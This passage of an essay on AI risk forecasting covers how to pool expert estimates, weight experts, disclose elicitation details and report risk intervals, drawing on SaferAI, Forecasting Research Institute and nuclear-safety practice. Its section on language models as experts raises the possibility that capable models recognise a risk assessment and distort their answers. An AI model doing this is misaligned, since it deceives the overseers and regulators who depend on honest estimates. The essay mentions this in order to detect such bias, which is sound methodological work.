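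Forecasters sometimes try to account for experts having separate information by "extremising" the pooled estimate. They raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. For the five experts in the earlier example, a power of 1.5 turns 2.5% into 0.4%.

For a catastrophe, extremising in this way could move the estimate in the wrong direction, because it assumes that someone with no evidence would start at 50%. If that person would start at 0.1%, the experts' pooled 2.5% reflects evidence that the risk is higher than that, and combining their separate evidence should raise the estimate further. Applying the same power to the change from 0.1% gives 11.6%. The choice of starting point changes the answer by a factor of nearly 30, and there is no record on which to base that choice for an unprecedented event.

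Experts may also share some information but not all of it. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same stream of news but stop at different times. The last to stop knows everything the others know, so that expert's forecast is the best. Nobody knows who stopped last, but the more extreme forecasts tend to come from those who watched longer. The geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean in this simulation because it gives extreme forecasts more influence. There was no reason to extremise the result.

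### The record on ordinary forecasts

The geometric mean of odds has generally been more accurate than the arithmetic mean on questions with known answers. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared rules using more than 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about world politics. The geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean and the median. An extremised version, which raises the combined odds to a power to move them further from even, did best of all, but they chose the power after seeing the answers, which favours that version in the comparison.

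The forecasting site Metaculus offers a larger test. The table gives the Brier score for 847 resolved yes-or-no questions. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

| Rule | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
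| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every rule by more than switching from the worst rule to the best did. An organiser with limited time might therefore do better to ask people to update their forecasts than to look for a better rule.

Extremising had mixed results on Metaculus. Raising the odds to the power of 2.5 made the forecasts worse on a scoring rule that penalises confident errors heavily, while a power of 1.5 improved them on recent questions. The community was quite underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a correction that would have helped in the early years could make later forecasts worse.

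These tests favour the geometric mean of odds for everyday forecasting, but they give little guidance on risks of one in a thousand. When all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the rules usually differ by no more than about three percentage points. Brier scores are also barely affected by errors in very small probabilities. If an event's true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% raises the expected score by less than 0.0001, although the forecast is ten times too high.

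The best way to combine estimates can also depend on how forecasts are scored. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and an analyst wants a combined estimate that scores better than picking one of them at random, whatever the outcome. The arithmetic mean, 30%, guarantees the largest improvement under the Brier score. The geometric mean of odds, 25%, does so under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is −ln(p) if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of p. Neyman and Roughgarden proved a general version of this result. In the Metaculus data, though, the geometric mean of odds did better even on the Brier score.

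### Should better experts count for more?

NUREG-1150 used the simplest linear pool, an equally weighted average of the distributions from the experts on each panel. Nobody had to judge which expert was best, and disagreement within a panel widened the combined distribution. But equal weighting also gave an expert with a poor grasp of probability as much influence as the others.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed his "classical model" of expert judgment at Delft in the Netherlands, proposed weighting experts by their performance on a test. Analysts ask each expert to estimate ten or more quantities whose true values the analysts know, or will soon know, but the experts don't. The experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for both these test quantities and the quantities of interest.

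Each expert then gets two scores. The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the expert were perfectly calibrated. For a perfectly calibrated expert, on average 5% of the true values fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile. The information score is higher for narrower distributions. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts with a calibration score below a cutoff get no weight. The analysts use these weights to form a linear pool.

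Calibration matters most because its score falls so quickly. The table shows the calibration scores of experts who answered ten test questions, with errors balanced above and below.

| True values outside the expert's 90% intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 out of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 out of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 out of 10 | 0.002 |

An expert with six misses would have to be more than 400 times as informative as one with two misses to get the same weight. So one or two people on a panel of a dozen can get nearly all the weight. That may be right if the others are badly calibrated, but ten questions are a small sample, and a well-calibrated expert can have four misses through bad luck.

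Performance weights tend to look good on the questions used to calculate them, so a fair test uses other questions. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights, and compared the pooled estimate with the answer to the omitted question. He found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that the procedure was biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question raises the weight of experts who did badly on it, and the pooled estimate is then tested on that same question.

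In a larger test published in 2017, Colson and Cooke used some of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. This is good evidence that past calibration predicts calibration on similar questions, although it comes from the method's developer and a colleague. The test questions all came from the experts' own field, so the test can't show whether the weights still help for a quantity far outside anyone's experience.

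In climate science, Bamber and colleagues used performance weights in their ice-sheet elicitation. AI researchers could do the same with questions on benchmark scores or recorded cyber attacks. For a question such as extinction by 2100, the analyst should at least check whether equal weights give a very different answer.

### The "Dissolving AI Risk" dispute

"Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay, reached a headline result that depended on the choice of average. Bates, posting on a forum as Froolow, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that wanted to know whether it was wrong about the risk. The fund had given 3% as an example of a probability low enough to change its plans substantially.

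Bates had surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk and asked them for the probability of each of six steps on the way to a catastrophe. In each of 5,000 simulations, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of odds across the simulations was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure. The arithmetic mean was about 9.6%, well above the fund's 3%.

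Commenters objected that the geometric mean can understate the overall probability. If the toss of a fair coin decides whether a risk is 1% or 50%, the overall probability is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%. The objection is sound here because the simulations were supposed to represent possible worlds with different levels of risk, and the probability of a catastrophe across those worlds is an arithmetic mean. Bates replied that either average was defensible and that the distribution mattered more.

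A second objection was to mixing different people's answers at random. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average total is only 2.6%, because most simulations include several of the 10% answers. Mixing is harmless only if a person's answer to one step doesn't help predict their answers to the others.

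In response, Bates recalculated the totals with each respondent's answers kept together.

| Treatment of the answers | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed at random across respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Kept together for each respondent | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The same survey can therefore produce a headline estimate from 1.6% to 17.3%. The choice of average changes the result by a factor of six or more, and mixing the answers changes the arithmetic mean by nearly a factor of two. One defender of the geometric mean of odds agreed that mixing was the bigger mistake and would have pooled the respondents' own totals, which gives 2.3%.

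Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, later published a contest version of the essay. More recent modellers have avoided the mixing problem. For example, Murray and colleagues used an equal-weight linear pool of each expert's own totals for SaferAI's cyber models.

The organisers of AI risk surveys still haven't agreed on which average to report. LEAP's 2% risk by 2050, for example, is a median. A government calculating an expected loss would need the mean, which could be several times higher if a minority of the experts gave much higher estimates than the rest.

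## What should be disclosed about an expert elicitation?

Bates could correct the figures in "Dissolving AI Risk" because the survey data showed which answers came from the same person. Most readers of an AI risk estimate see only the combined number, so they can't make corrections like this.

SaferAI elicited its cyber risk estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe step by step in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts research the questions and send in private estimates. They then see everyone's answers under codenames, discuss them with a facilitator, and give a second private estimate, which the analysts combine. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree.

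### What each step can hide

The choice of experts can determine the result before anyone answers a question. Suppose 30 people are qualified to judge a risk, and half would put it at 0.1% and half at 5%. Ten people drawn at random would almost certainly give a mean between 1% and 4%. An organiser who happened to know only people who would say 0.1% would get a mean of 0.1%, even if every later step was done correctly.

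Hemming and colleagues warn that age, experience and publications are poor guides to who will give good estimates. They recommend a varied group of about 10 to 20 people, although the evidence suggests little improvement beyond 6 to 12. For SaferAI's study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Both numbers are useful to readers because the 34 who did not take part may have held different views. For example, someone who thinks AI matters little to cybercrime may not want to spend weeks estimating its effects.

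Briefing material can pull experts' answers towards the same figure. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, so Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until after the first estimates. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI instead gave their experts as much context as they could when asking for estimates, including base rates, incident reports and similar past cases. This is defensible, since experts with no data struggle to give an informed answer. But to judge whether nine similar estimates are independent, a reader needs to see the briefing pack and know when the experts received it.

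The wording of a question can leave unclear what the answer means. Experts using IDEA give a "best guess", but the question doesn't specify whether this is a mean, a median or the most likely value. SaferAI's analysts treated it as the most likely value. For Developers A and B, the mean is more than 100 times that value, so an analyst who misread the best guess could be wrong by that factor.

IDEA also has a shorter format for the probability of a single event, such as a catastrophe by 2050. Experts give a lowest, a highest and a best probability, but they don't say how confident they are in the range. Hemming and colleagues explain that this spares people from putting a probability on a probability. But without a stated confidence level, nobody can convert the range to a 90% interval. Anyone who uses this format for an AI catastrophe should state beside the result that the range has no confidence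 level.

A report should also disclose the layout and number of questions. SaferAI's human experts saw all five benchmark tasks for a factor together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily higher estimates for harder tasks. Each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates per round for a single risk model. To reduce the load, the researchers didn't ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Raising the success rate of one such step from 85% to 100% would increase the result by only 18%, but the same rise in three steps could increase it by 63%.

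Organisers usually train the experts before the first round. Hemming and colleagues suggest practice questions that resolve quickly, such as questions about the weather or stock prices, and SaferAI used simple calibration exercises. This practice can affect which answers seem normal. Someone who has just practised on probabilities of 10% and 30% may feel that 0.01% is extreme. Organisers should therefore publish the exercises and preferably the scores, which would be at least weak evidence of how reliable each expert's intervals are.

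Analysts nearly always have to clean the first-round estimates, because experts type numbers into the wrong boxes or give proportions instead of percentages. Hemming and colleagues tell analysts to check apparent mistakes with the expert, since an analyst who changes 0.5 to 50% without asking may have multiplied a considered answer of 0.5% by 100. Hemming and colleagues also exclude anyone who drops out after the first round from the final result. If nine experts say 1% and three say 20%, the mean is 5.75%, but it falls to 1% if those three drop out, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

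The discussion can change the result even more. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the estimates were 0.5 or less, but the other was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

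When the answer to a question can't be checked, as with the probability of a catastrophe, readers need the experts' estimates from before and after discussion and the reasons they gave for changing them. If a group persuades an expert with an unusually high estimate to lower it, nobody could tell whether the discussion corrected a mistake or pressured the one person who understood the danger, and the final mean would look the same in both cases. Discussion does usually seem to help. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled judgments almost always beat individual ones and that discussion improved estimates further, but it used questions whose answers the researchers could check.

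The last step is to combine the experts' answers. Analysts who choose a pooling rule after seeing the answers can pick the one that gives the result they prefer, so they should name the rule beforehand and keep a dated copy of it.

### What existing standards put on record

Several fields have rules or established practice for documenting expert judgment. After using expert panels in NUREG-1150, the NRC wrote NUREG-1563 for judgments about nuclear waste disposal. The SSHAC process covers earthquake hazard. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) issued its guidance in 2014. Most recently, *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* by Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) set out a checklist for health research studies that seek agreement among a panel.

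| Standard | What goes on record | Individual judgments |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-1150 (1990) | The issues put to each panel, the experts' reasoning, and the method of combination | Published in supporting volumes, with a letter for each expert |
| NUREG-1563 (1996) | Nine steps, from the objectives to the final documentation, and any potential conflicts of interest | Kept with their reasons; experts should be willing to be identified publicly with them |
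| SSHAC (1997) | The data and models considered, the reasons for the weights, and the peer review | Each evaluator's own assessment in the most elaborate studies (Level 4); a joint assessment by a small team in Level 3 |
| EFSA (2014) | The questions, the choice of experts, the elicitation method and the results | Reported without linking answers to names |
| ACCORD (2024) | 35 items, 21 of them about methods | Written for panels seeking agreement, with no special rules for probability distributions |

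Guidance disagrees most clearly on whether to publicly link experts' names to their answers. NUREG-1563 favours experts who will stand behind their answers in public, while EFSA protects experts from being identified with theirs. The question only partly applies to a Level 3 SSHAC study, because the team has to represent the whole range of technically defensible views, including views that no member holds. Publishing each member's private opinion would not show whether the team had done this, so readers have to rely on the team's written reasons and on the peer reviewers.

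ACCORD is the easiest of the five to copy because it is a checklist, which makes omissions obvious. Gattrell and colleagues wrote it after a review found that health researchers often failed to report how they chose the panel, how many people answered each round, how they kept answers anonymous, or what feedback panellists received. The checklist, as reprinted in *Improving the Transparency and Replicability of Consensus Methods*, also has items for advance registration of the study and the expertise of the people who directed it.

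ACCORD's own development shows why such details matter. Gattrell and colleagues invited 133 people, of whom 72 agreed to take part, and 58, 54 and 51 completed the three rounds. With these figures, readers can see that 29% of the panel did not complete the final round, and can consider whether the checklist reflects the views of those who stayed rather than those of the whole panel.

Gattrell and colleagues say the ACCORD checklist is not meant for fields outside health, though *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* suggests it may help in related fields, such as the social sciences. AI researchers could borrow most of it but would have to add items on what percentiles the experts gave, which curves the analysts fitted, and how the experts performed on questions with known answers.

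### The case for publishing every expert's distribution

Hemming and colleagues recommend showing each expert's second-round estimate beside the group's. Readers who distrust the analysts' pooling rule can then apply another. They can't do this with only the pooled figure, because very different sets of estimates can produce the same one. If ten experts all say 5%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are both 5%. If five say 0.1% and five say 9.9%, the arithmetic mean is still 5%, but the geometric mean of odds is about 1%.

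Nobody on the second panel believes the risk is near 5%. A regulator should respond to such a split by finding out what the two halves disagree about, which might be a single assumption. A wide pooled interval doesn't show the split, because it would also be wide if every expert were equally unsure.

Individual answers can also expose mistakes. Murray and colleagues noticed that one of SaferAI's experts gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently ignoring the baseline, and that another gave identical estimates for every benchmark task attached to a factor. The experts may have had good reasons for these answers, but a reader who saw only the average would not know to ask about them.

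Most of these checks require each expert to have the same codename throughout. Readers need to match each expert's first and second estimates to measure how much the discussion changed them. They also need to match an expert's answers across questions to multiply them together, as Bates eventually did.

### Anonymity, candour and security

The main argument against publishing answers under experts' names is that the experts may be less honest. An employee of an AI company who privately puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% might say 1% if the answer could reach an employer or a newspaper. Evan Hubinger's estimate became international news under his name. Defenders of naming reply that people take more care over answers they may have to defend, and that readers can't check unnamed experts for conflicts of interest. Both effects are plausible, but fear of the consequences seems the bigger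 problem for AI companies' staff and contractors. Publishing the distributions without the names is therefore probably the better default.

IDEA's codenames are a reasonable compromise. Experts can choose their own, and Hemming and colleagues suggest asking separately for permission to publish names and credentials. The public then knows who was on the panel and what answers it gave, but not who gave which answer. The organisers still know, and an expert may not trust them. The survey platform can remove identities before the organisers see the answers. *ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice* describes a plan to do this. Nobody can then check whether experts with a financial interest gave lower estimates, unless the platform keeps a label marking those experts' answers.

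Codenames don't hide experts' identities well on small panels. If only one of nine experts has negotiated with ransomware gangs, a comment about how gangs set their demands identifies that person. Withholding individual answers doesn't always keep them private, since either member of a two-person panel can work out the other's estimate from the published mean. Organisers can publish the numbers under codenames but summarise the whole group's reasons together, or let an independent reviewer examine the full record and report on it. They should also tell experts about the risk of identification before the first round, while they can still decline.

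Publishing the reasons for an estimate may also help an attacker, because a specialist who explains why a safeguard would fail has described a way around it. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported sharing general findings widely and restricting detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies. They thought a risk model's structure would often be more useful to others than its raw parameter values, which can be more sensitive.

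This is a good reason to withhold some distributions, but not all of them. A criminal would learn almost nothing from a set of estimates for total annual damage, but could learn which step of an attack an AI system makes easiest from estimates for each step. A developer could therefore publish every expert's distribution for the overall risk, and give the step-by-step estimates and written reasons to a regulator.

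Developers may still prefer to say nothing, because a published scenario could be used against them in court if the harm occurs before they have a safeguard in place. Some workshop participants proposed legal protection for good-faith disclosures. That would remove one excuse for silence, but the law would need to distinguish developers who worked on the danger they reported from those who carried on as before.

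### When a developer chooses the experts

A developer seeking an estimate of its own system's risk may select, pay or employ the experts. Payment is hard to avoid, since SaferAI's method can take up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. But a consultant who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid giving the most alarming answer. Employees have a stronger reason, because their jobs may depend on the product. They also know the system better than anyone else, so excluding them could make the estimate worse.

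One solution is to let employees brief the panel and answer its questions without giving estimates. Another is to publish the result with and without the employees' estimates. Suppose six outside experts give a mean of 2% and three employees give a mean of 0.2%. The combined mean is 1.4%. The employees' estimates may be lower because they know about safeguards that outsiders haven't seen, or because they want the system released. Publishing both results lets readers see that the employees lowered the estimate and ask why, although the numbers alone don't show the reason.

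Developers can also influence a panel through the questions. Hemming and colleagues have the "problem owner", the person or body that needs the answer, review the questions before the experts see them. A developer in this role could narrow "a catastrophe to which the system contributes" to "a catastrophe the system directly causes" and get a lower estimate from the same experts. An outside reviewer should approve the final wording, and the developer should keep the earlier drafts.

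Jackson and colleagues report a warning from the workshop against letting an organisation sell services to a developer and later audit its risk model. Participants also discussed drawing evaluators from a pool of independent organisations, and the researchers list random assignment as a topic for further work. Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator. It would be difficult at first, because few people understand both AI and a field such as bioweapons, and many of them may already have worked for a developer.

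The workshop paper, for example, compares two methods of AI risk modelling, and its authors include people who developed each one. Readers can see that interest and allow for it.

### Language models as experts

When organisers use language models in place of people, they can disclose far more, because disclosure can't harm an expert's career. The table shows what SaferAI reported about its simulated experts.

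| Detail | SaferAI's simulated experts | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Another version may answer differently |
| Prompts | Five invented cybersecurity specialists, each with a background and a way of thinking | Wording can shift the estimates |
| Sampling settings | Temperature of 1.0 | A higher temperature makes answers vary more from run to run |
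| Number of runs | One per invented specialist | A single run may be unusual |
| Human comparison | Nine experts, on one of the nine risk models | Readers can see where the two differ |

Running each specialist only once is a weakness, because at a temperature of 1.0 the same prompt can produce a different estimate each time. If the five specialists answer 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 14%, the spread could reflect five different views or random variation around a single view. Running each specialist ten times would distinguish the two at little extra cost.

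Murray and colleagues included prompts in an appendix to their methodology paper and said in their cyber paper that they would release its code and prompts later. Readers need the exact prompts used to produce each published figure, since researchers often change prompts between a trial and the main study.

A forecast that updates itself also needs a record of which models produced it. The Forecasting Research Institute discloses the four models behind AIRO, the date it queried them and the rule for combining their answers. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on a capability index, one per model family, so a new release can replace an older model. The headline probability could then change even if nothing had happened in the world. Separate forecasts for each model let readers check for this and see that all four models at launch came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

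The best evidence on whether simulated experts can replace people comes from comparisons with human panels. On the risk model that both groups estimated, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. Such gaps multiply, so two factors that are each 70% too low make the total 91% too low. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

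Even the smaller gap in the probabilities could matter in a long chain of steps. If ten probabilities were each 6% too low, their product would be 46% too low. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI system that could do harder tasks, although the prompt described this system as able to do all the easier ones too.

SaferAI's researchers tested the approach in four ways before using it widely. The language model correctly distinguished harder benchmark tasks from easier ones, generally gave higher risk estimates for more capable AI, and adjusted its estimates sensibly when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. In the fourth test, its estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. This result is hard to interpret because nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The other three show that the model's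 answers are coherent, which is necessary but not sufficient for accurate estimates.

The workshop participants were interested in simulated experts, mainly because human experts are scarce and expensive, but some doubted that there was enough evidence for the method. Jackson and colleagues, who published their account of the workshop on 17 September 2026, add that policymakers may trust a human panel more even when a language model forecasts equally well. Organisers can partly address this by having people review the estimates, as SaferAI did with one cybersecurity expert. Organisers should also disclose the reviewer's changes so that readers can tell whose judgment the estimates reflect.

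A more serious problem is that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they describe. Jackson and colleagues suggest that more capable models may recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment and distort their answers. A developer could leave out its own models and use several from other companies, but those models may still share a bias, and disclosing their prompts and settings would not reveal it. To check for such a bias, human experts would have to answer a sample of the same questions before seeing the models' estimates.

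## What would make two AI risk intervals comparable?

SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts are two of the better documented AI risk estimates, but a reader can't tell from their headline figures which risk is larger or which estimate is less certain. The SaferAI figures in the table are for attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They come from simulated experts, because Murray and colleagues show the human panel's total risk only in charts.

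| What a reader needs | SaferAI, ransomware model | Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Expected annual loss worldwide from one kind of attack | Probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years |
| Period | One year | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Conditions | Attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025 | None for the headline figures; separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress |
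| Central value | Most likely value, $103 million | Median, 0.3%, 2% and 5% |
| Interval | 5th to 95th percentile, $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | None in the announcement |
| Uncertainty covered | The model's inputs, including disagreement between experts | Not applicable without an interval |
| Pooling rule | Equal-weight mixture | Median |
| Who judged | Five simulated experts | AI experts surveyed from 19 May to 10 June 2026 |
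| Grade for the evidence | None, but a warning against using the exact numbers | None in the announcement |

### Which gaps can a reader fill?

If SaferAI's distribution is roughly lognormal, its percentiles imply the missing median and mean, about $124 million and $450 million. Such a distribution would peak near $9 million on a linear axis, but at the median on a logarithmic one. The $103 million is therefore probably the peak on a logarithmic axis, so readers can treat it as close to a median.

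The published inputs also make it possible to compare risk with and without AI inside SaferAI's own model. For a world without useful AI, Murray and colleagues multiply the most likely values: 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per attack. The result is $102 million a year. Multiplying the most likely values for attackers with AI gives about $258 million, two and a half times as much. The $103 million figure for attackers with AI comes from a simulation, so comparing it with the $102 million makes AI look harmless when the difference in method hides the increase.

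The panel's forecast is harder to complete, because a median of 2% by 2050 is compatible with any mean from 1% to 51%. Half the experts could have given any answer from 2% to 100%. Quartiles would narrow that range. If they were 0.5% and 8%, for example, the mean would be between 2.6% and 28%. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier report from the same panel, gave quartiles and deciles as well as medians.

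Quartiles would still show only how much the experts disagreed. *Surveys of Professionals*, Clements's review of economic forecasting surveys, treats disagreement between forecasters and the uncertainty each one reports as separate measures. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation across all the panel's questions. If both followed bell curves, an interval covering both would be about 1.4 times as wide as one covering disagreement alone. This correction suits forecasts of quantities such as financial losses, but not forecasts of a yes-or-no catastrophe, where an expert's single probability already expresses the uncertainty about whether the event will happen.

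Comparing dollars with deaths requires a value judgment. For some questions on its AIRO dashboard, the Forecasting Research Institute treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equally severe, which implies $2.2 million per death. At that rate, the deaths of 10% of humanity would equal about $1,800 trillion in damage, many times the world's annual output. Any comparison with SaferAI's ransomware losses would depend almost entirely on the dollar value assigned to each death.

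The panel's forecast of cybercrime is a better match for SaferAI's model, because both are in dollars per year. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion in losses to the FBI in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A lognormal distribution with those values has a 90% interval of about $35 billion to $140 billion, so the upper end is 4 times the lower end. In SaferAI's interval, the upper end is about 200 times the lower end. The panel's narrower interval doesn't show that it knows more, because its forecast covers many kinds of crime, whose ups and downs partly cancel out, while SaferAI's covers one narrow kind of attack.

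Ziosi and colleagues distinguish open problems in AI risk management that reflect a lack of scientific consensus from those that reflect a failure to carry out agreed practice. Most of the gaps here resemble the second kind, because reporting a mean, a date or a percentile requires no new research. But a reporting format can't resolve disagreements about valuing deaths in dollars or about whether the evidence justifies a number at all.

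### A specimen statement

The statement below includes what a reader would need. Model M is imaginary and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Statement for Model M (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Expected number per year of cyberattacks that cause at least $1 billion in losses and would have failed without Model M |
| System | Version 1.0, with web access, coding tools and its standard safeguards |
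| Central values | Mean 0.044, median 0.02 |
| Percentiles | 5th 0.0025, 25th 0.0085, 75th 0.047, 95th 0.16 |
| Epistemic part | The percentiles cover uncertainty about the number of attackers, their success rates and how much Model M helps them |
| Aleatory part | The chance of at least one such attack in a year is 2% at the median frequency, 15% at the 95th percentile and 4% overall |
| Confidence | Low: limited evidence (two small studies, no past attack of this kind), medium agreement |
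| Omissions | New kinds of attack and theft of the model (both would raise the estimate); improved defences (would lower it) |
| Main sensitivity | If every safeguard failed, the mean would be 0.13 |
| Pooling rule | Equal-weight linear pool, chosen before the first round; the geometric mean of the experts' means is 0.025 |
| Elicitation | 12 outside experts, two rounds; their 90% intervals contained 82% of the answers to 50 related questions |
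| Date and expiry | Issued 15 October 2026; expires 15 April 2027, or earlier if the developer adds tools or someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards |

The overall chance of 4% in the aleatory row is slightly below the mean frequency because a year with two attacks counts only once.

A second developer could use the same rows for another model, and a regulator would first check whether both developers had estimated the same quantity. If the second developer counted attacks above $100 million, the regulator would have to ask for a new estimate before comparing anything else. If only the percentiles or the pooling rule differed, the regulator could often convert one interval approximately to match the other.

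The system row matters because an AI model's abilities depend on what it is connected to. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. If two estimates specify only "Model M", one could describe a chatbot and the other an agent that runs its own code.

### Which conventions transfer?

The IPCC's separate grade for evidence transfers easily to AI risk estimates. The specimen's percentiles look like those for a pump with thousands of recorded starts, but the grade of "low" shows that they are less well founded. Developers could still grade themselves generously, since the IPCC has no formula for setting the grade. Listing the evidence beside the grade, as in the specimen, at least gives outsiders a basis for disagreeing.

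The IPCC's rule on when not to quantify is harder to adopt. The specimen is rated only low confidence, so applying the rule strictly would remove most of its numbers. This restraint suits the IPCC, which assesses research and doesn't license anything. But a developer has to decide whether to release Model M, and if its staff relied on a mean of 0.044, outsiders can't check the decision without that number.

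A reasonable adaptation would have developers publish any distribution that influenced a decision, together with its confidence grade. If analysts can't defend even an order of magnitude, they should give no number, and the developer should explain how it reached its decision without one.

The nuclear PRA convention of reporting a mean with percentiles works well for modelled losses and frequencies. SaferAI's implied mean is about 3.6 times its median and lies near the 79th percentile, within the range that NRC staff found typical of reactor studies. The convention works less well for the panel's catastrophe forecast, because percentiles of the experts' probabilities show only the spread of opinion and would need to be labelled as such.

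AI risk estimates can also adopt the nuclear practice of listing what they omit. Murray and colleagues already list many omissions, including improved defences, new kinds of attack, and attacks that partly succeed. They also assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, and suggest multiplying the estimate by the probability that they can. A reader who thinks this probability is 50% can therefore roughly adjust the estimate by halving it.

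However, the NRC's rule for dropping small contributions doesn't transfer to AI. An analyst can ignore an accident sequence that adds less than 1% to a known total, but nobody has a total for AI-enabled cybercrime, and SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only part of it. Analysts can instead say whether each omission makes the estimate too high or too low, which is a weaker substitute but still useful.

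### Where AI differs from reactors

Criminals respond to their opponents, whereas a pump's failure rate stays the same when engineers study it. Murray and colleagues cite figures from the security firm Secureworks on how long ransomware attackers spent inside a network before striking. The average fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023, probably because defenders had become better at spotting them. An analyst with good data from 2022 could have given a narrow interval that was wrong a year later. A risk interval should therefore come with an assumption about how attackers and defenders will react.

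AI may also change who the attacker is. According to Jackson and colleagues, existing frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, and do not account for an AI system that carries out an attack by itself.

Precedents are scarce even for the individual steps of an attack. Nuclear engineers can count how often a valve has failed to open, including in routine tests, but criminals rarely publish their failed attempts, and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. So breaking a catastrophe into smaller events, which gave nuclear analysts much of their data, helps less with AI.

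AI systems also change much faster than reactors. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks SaferAI uses. By October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55%. An estimate tied to a benchmark score, like SaferAI's, can stay useful longer than one for "current AI", but only until AI systems can do every task in the benchmark.

Experts' views can change quickly too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, and panellists' expectations had risen within nine months. Events can also make a survey out of date. Two days after the June 2026 survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. With an expiry date, readers know when to stop quoting an estimate, and triggers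 such as those in the specimen cover changes that happen before then.

### Bands, distributions and words

Some decisions don't need anything as elaborate as the specimen.

| Format | Decisions it can support | Decisions it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Order-of-magnitude bands | Ranking very different risks; choosing which to study first | Checking a limit that falls inside a band |
| Full distribution | Checking a limit; weighing costs and benefits; deciding whether to pay for more research | Any decision that needs more accuracy than the experts have |
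| Verbal grade without numbers | Applying a ban, or a rule that a particular capability triggers | Comparing developers; deciding how much to spend |

Bands are attractive because experts only have to make distinctions they can defend. Someone who can't choose between 0.02 and 0.04 attacks a year may still be sure that the rate isn't 0.0001. Experts can also place dozens of risks in bands in the time it takes to produce one full distribution. Bands are probably the best format for a first review of many risks.

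Wide bands can hide important changes, though. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues used MIT FutureTech's severity scale, whose top band covers economic losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. A safeguard that cut a possible loss from $5 trillion to $200 billion would leave the loss in the same band, so a government couldn't use the bands to decide whether the safeguard was worth its cost.

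A full distribution lets readers calculate whatever figures they need. If the specimen's distribution is lognormal, there is about a 10% chance that the true frequency exceeds 0.1 attacks a year, and a regulator could compare this with any tolerance it had set. A developer who publishes the distribution doesn't have to guess which limit a regulator will choose. Producing the distribution takes experts' time, though, and much of the tail may still depend on the curves the analysts fit.

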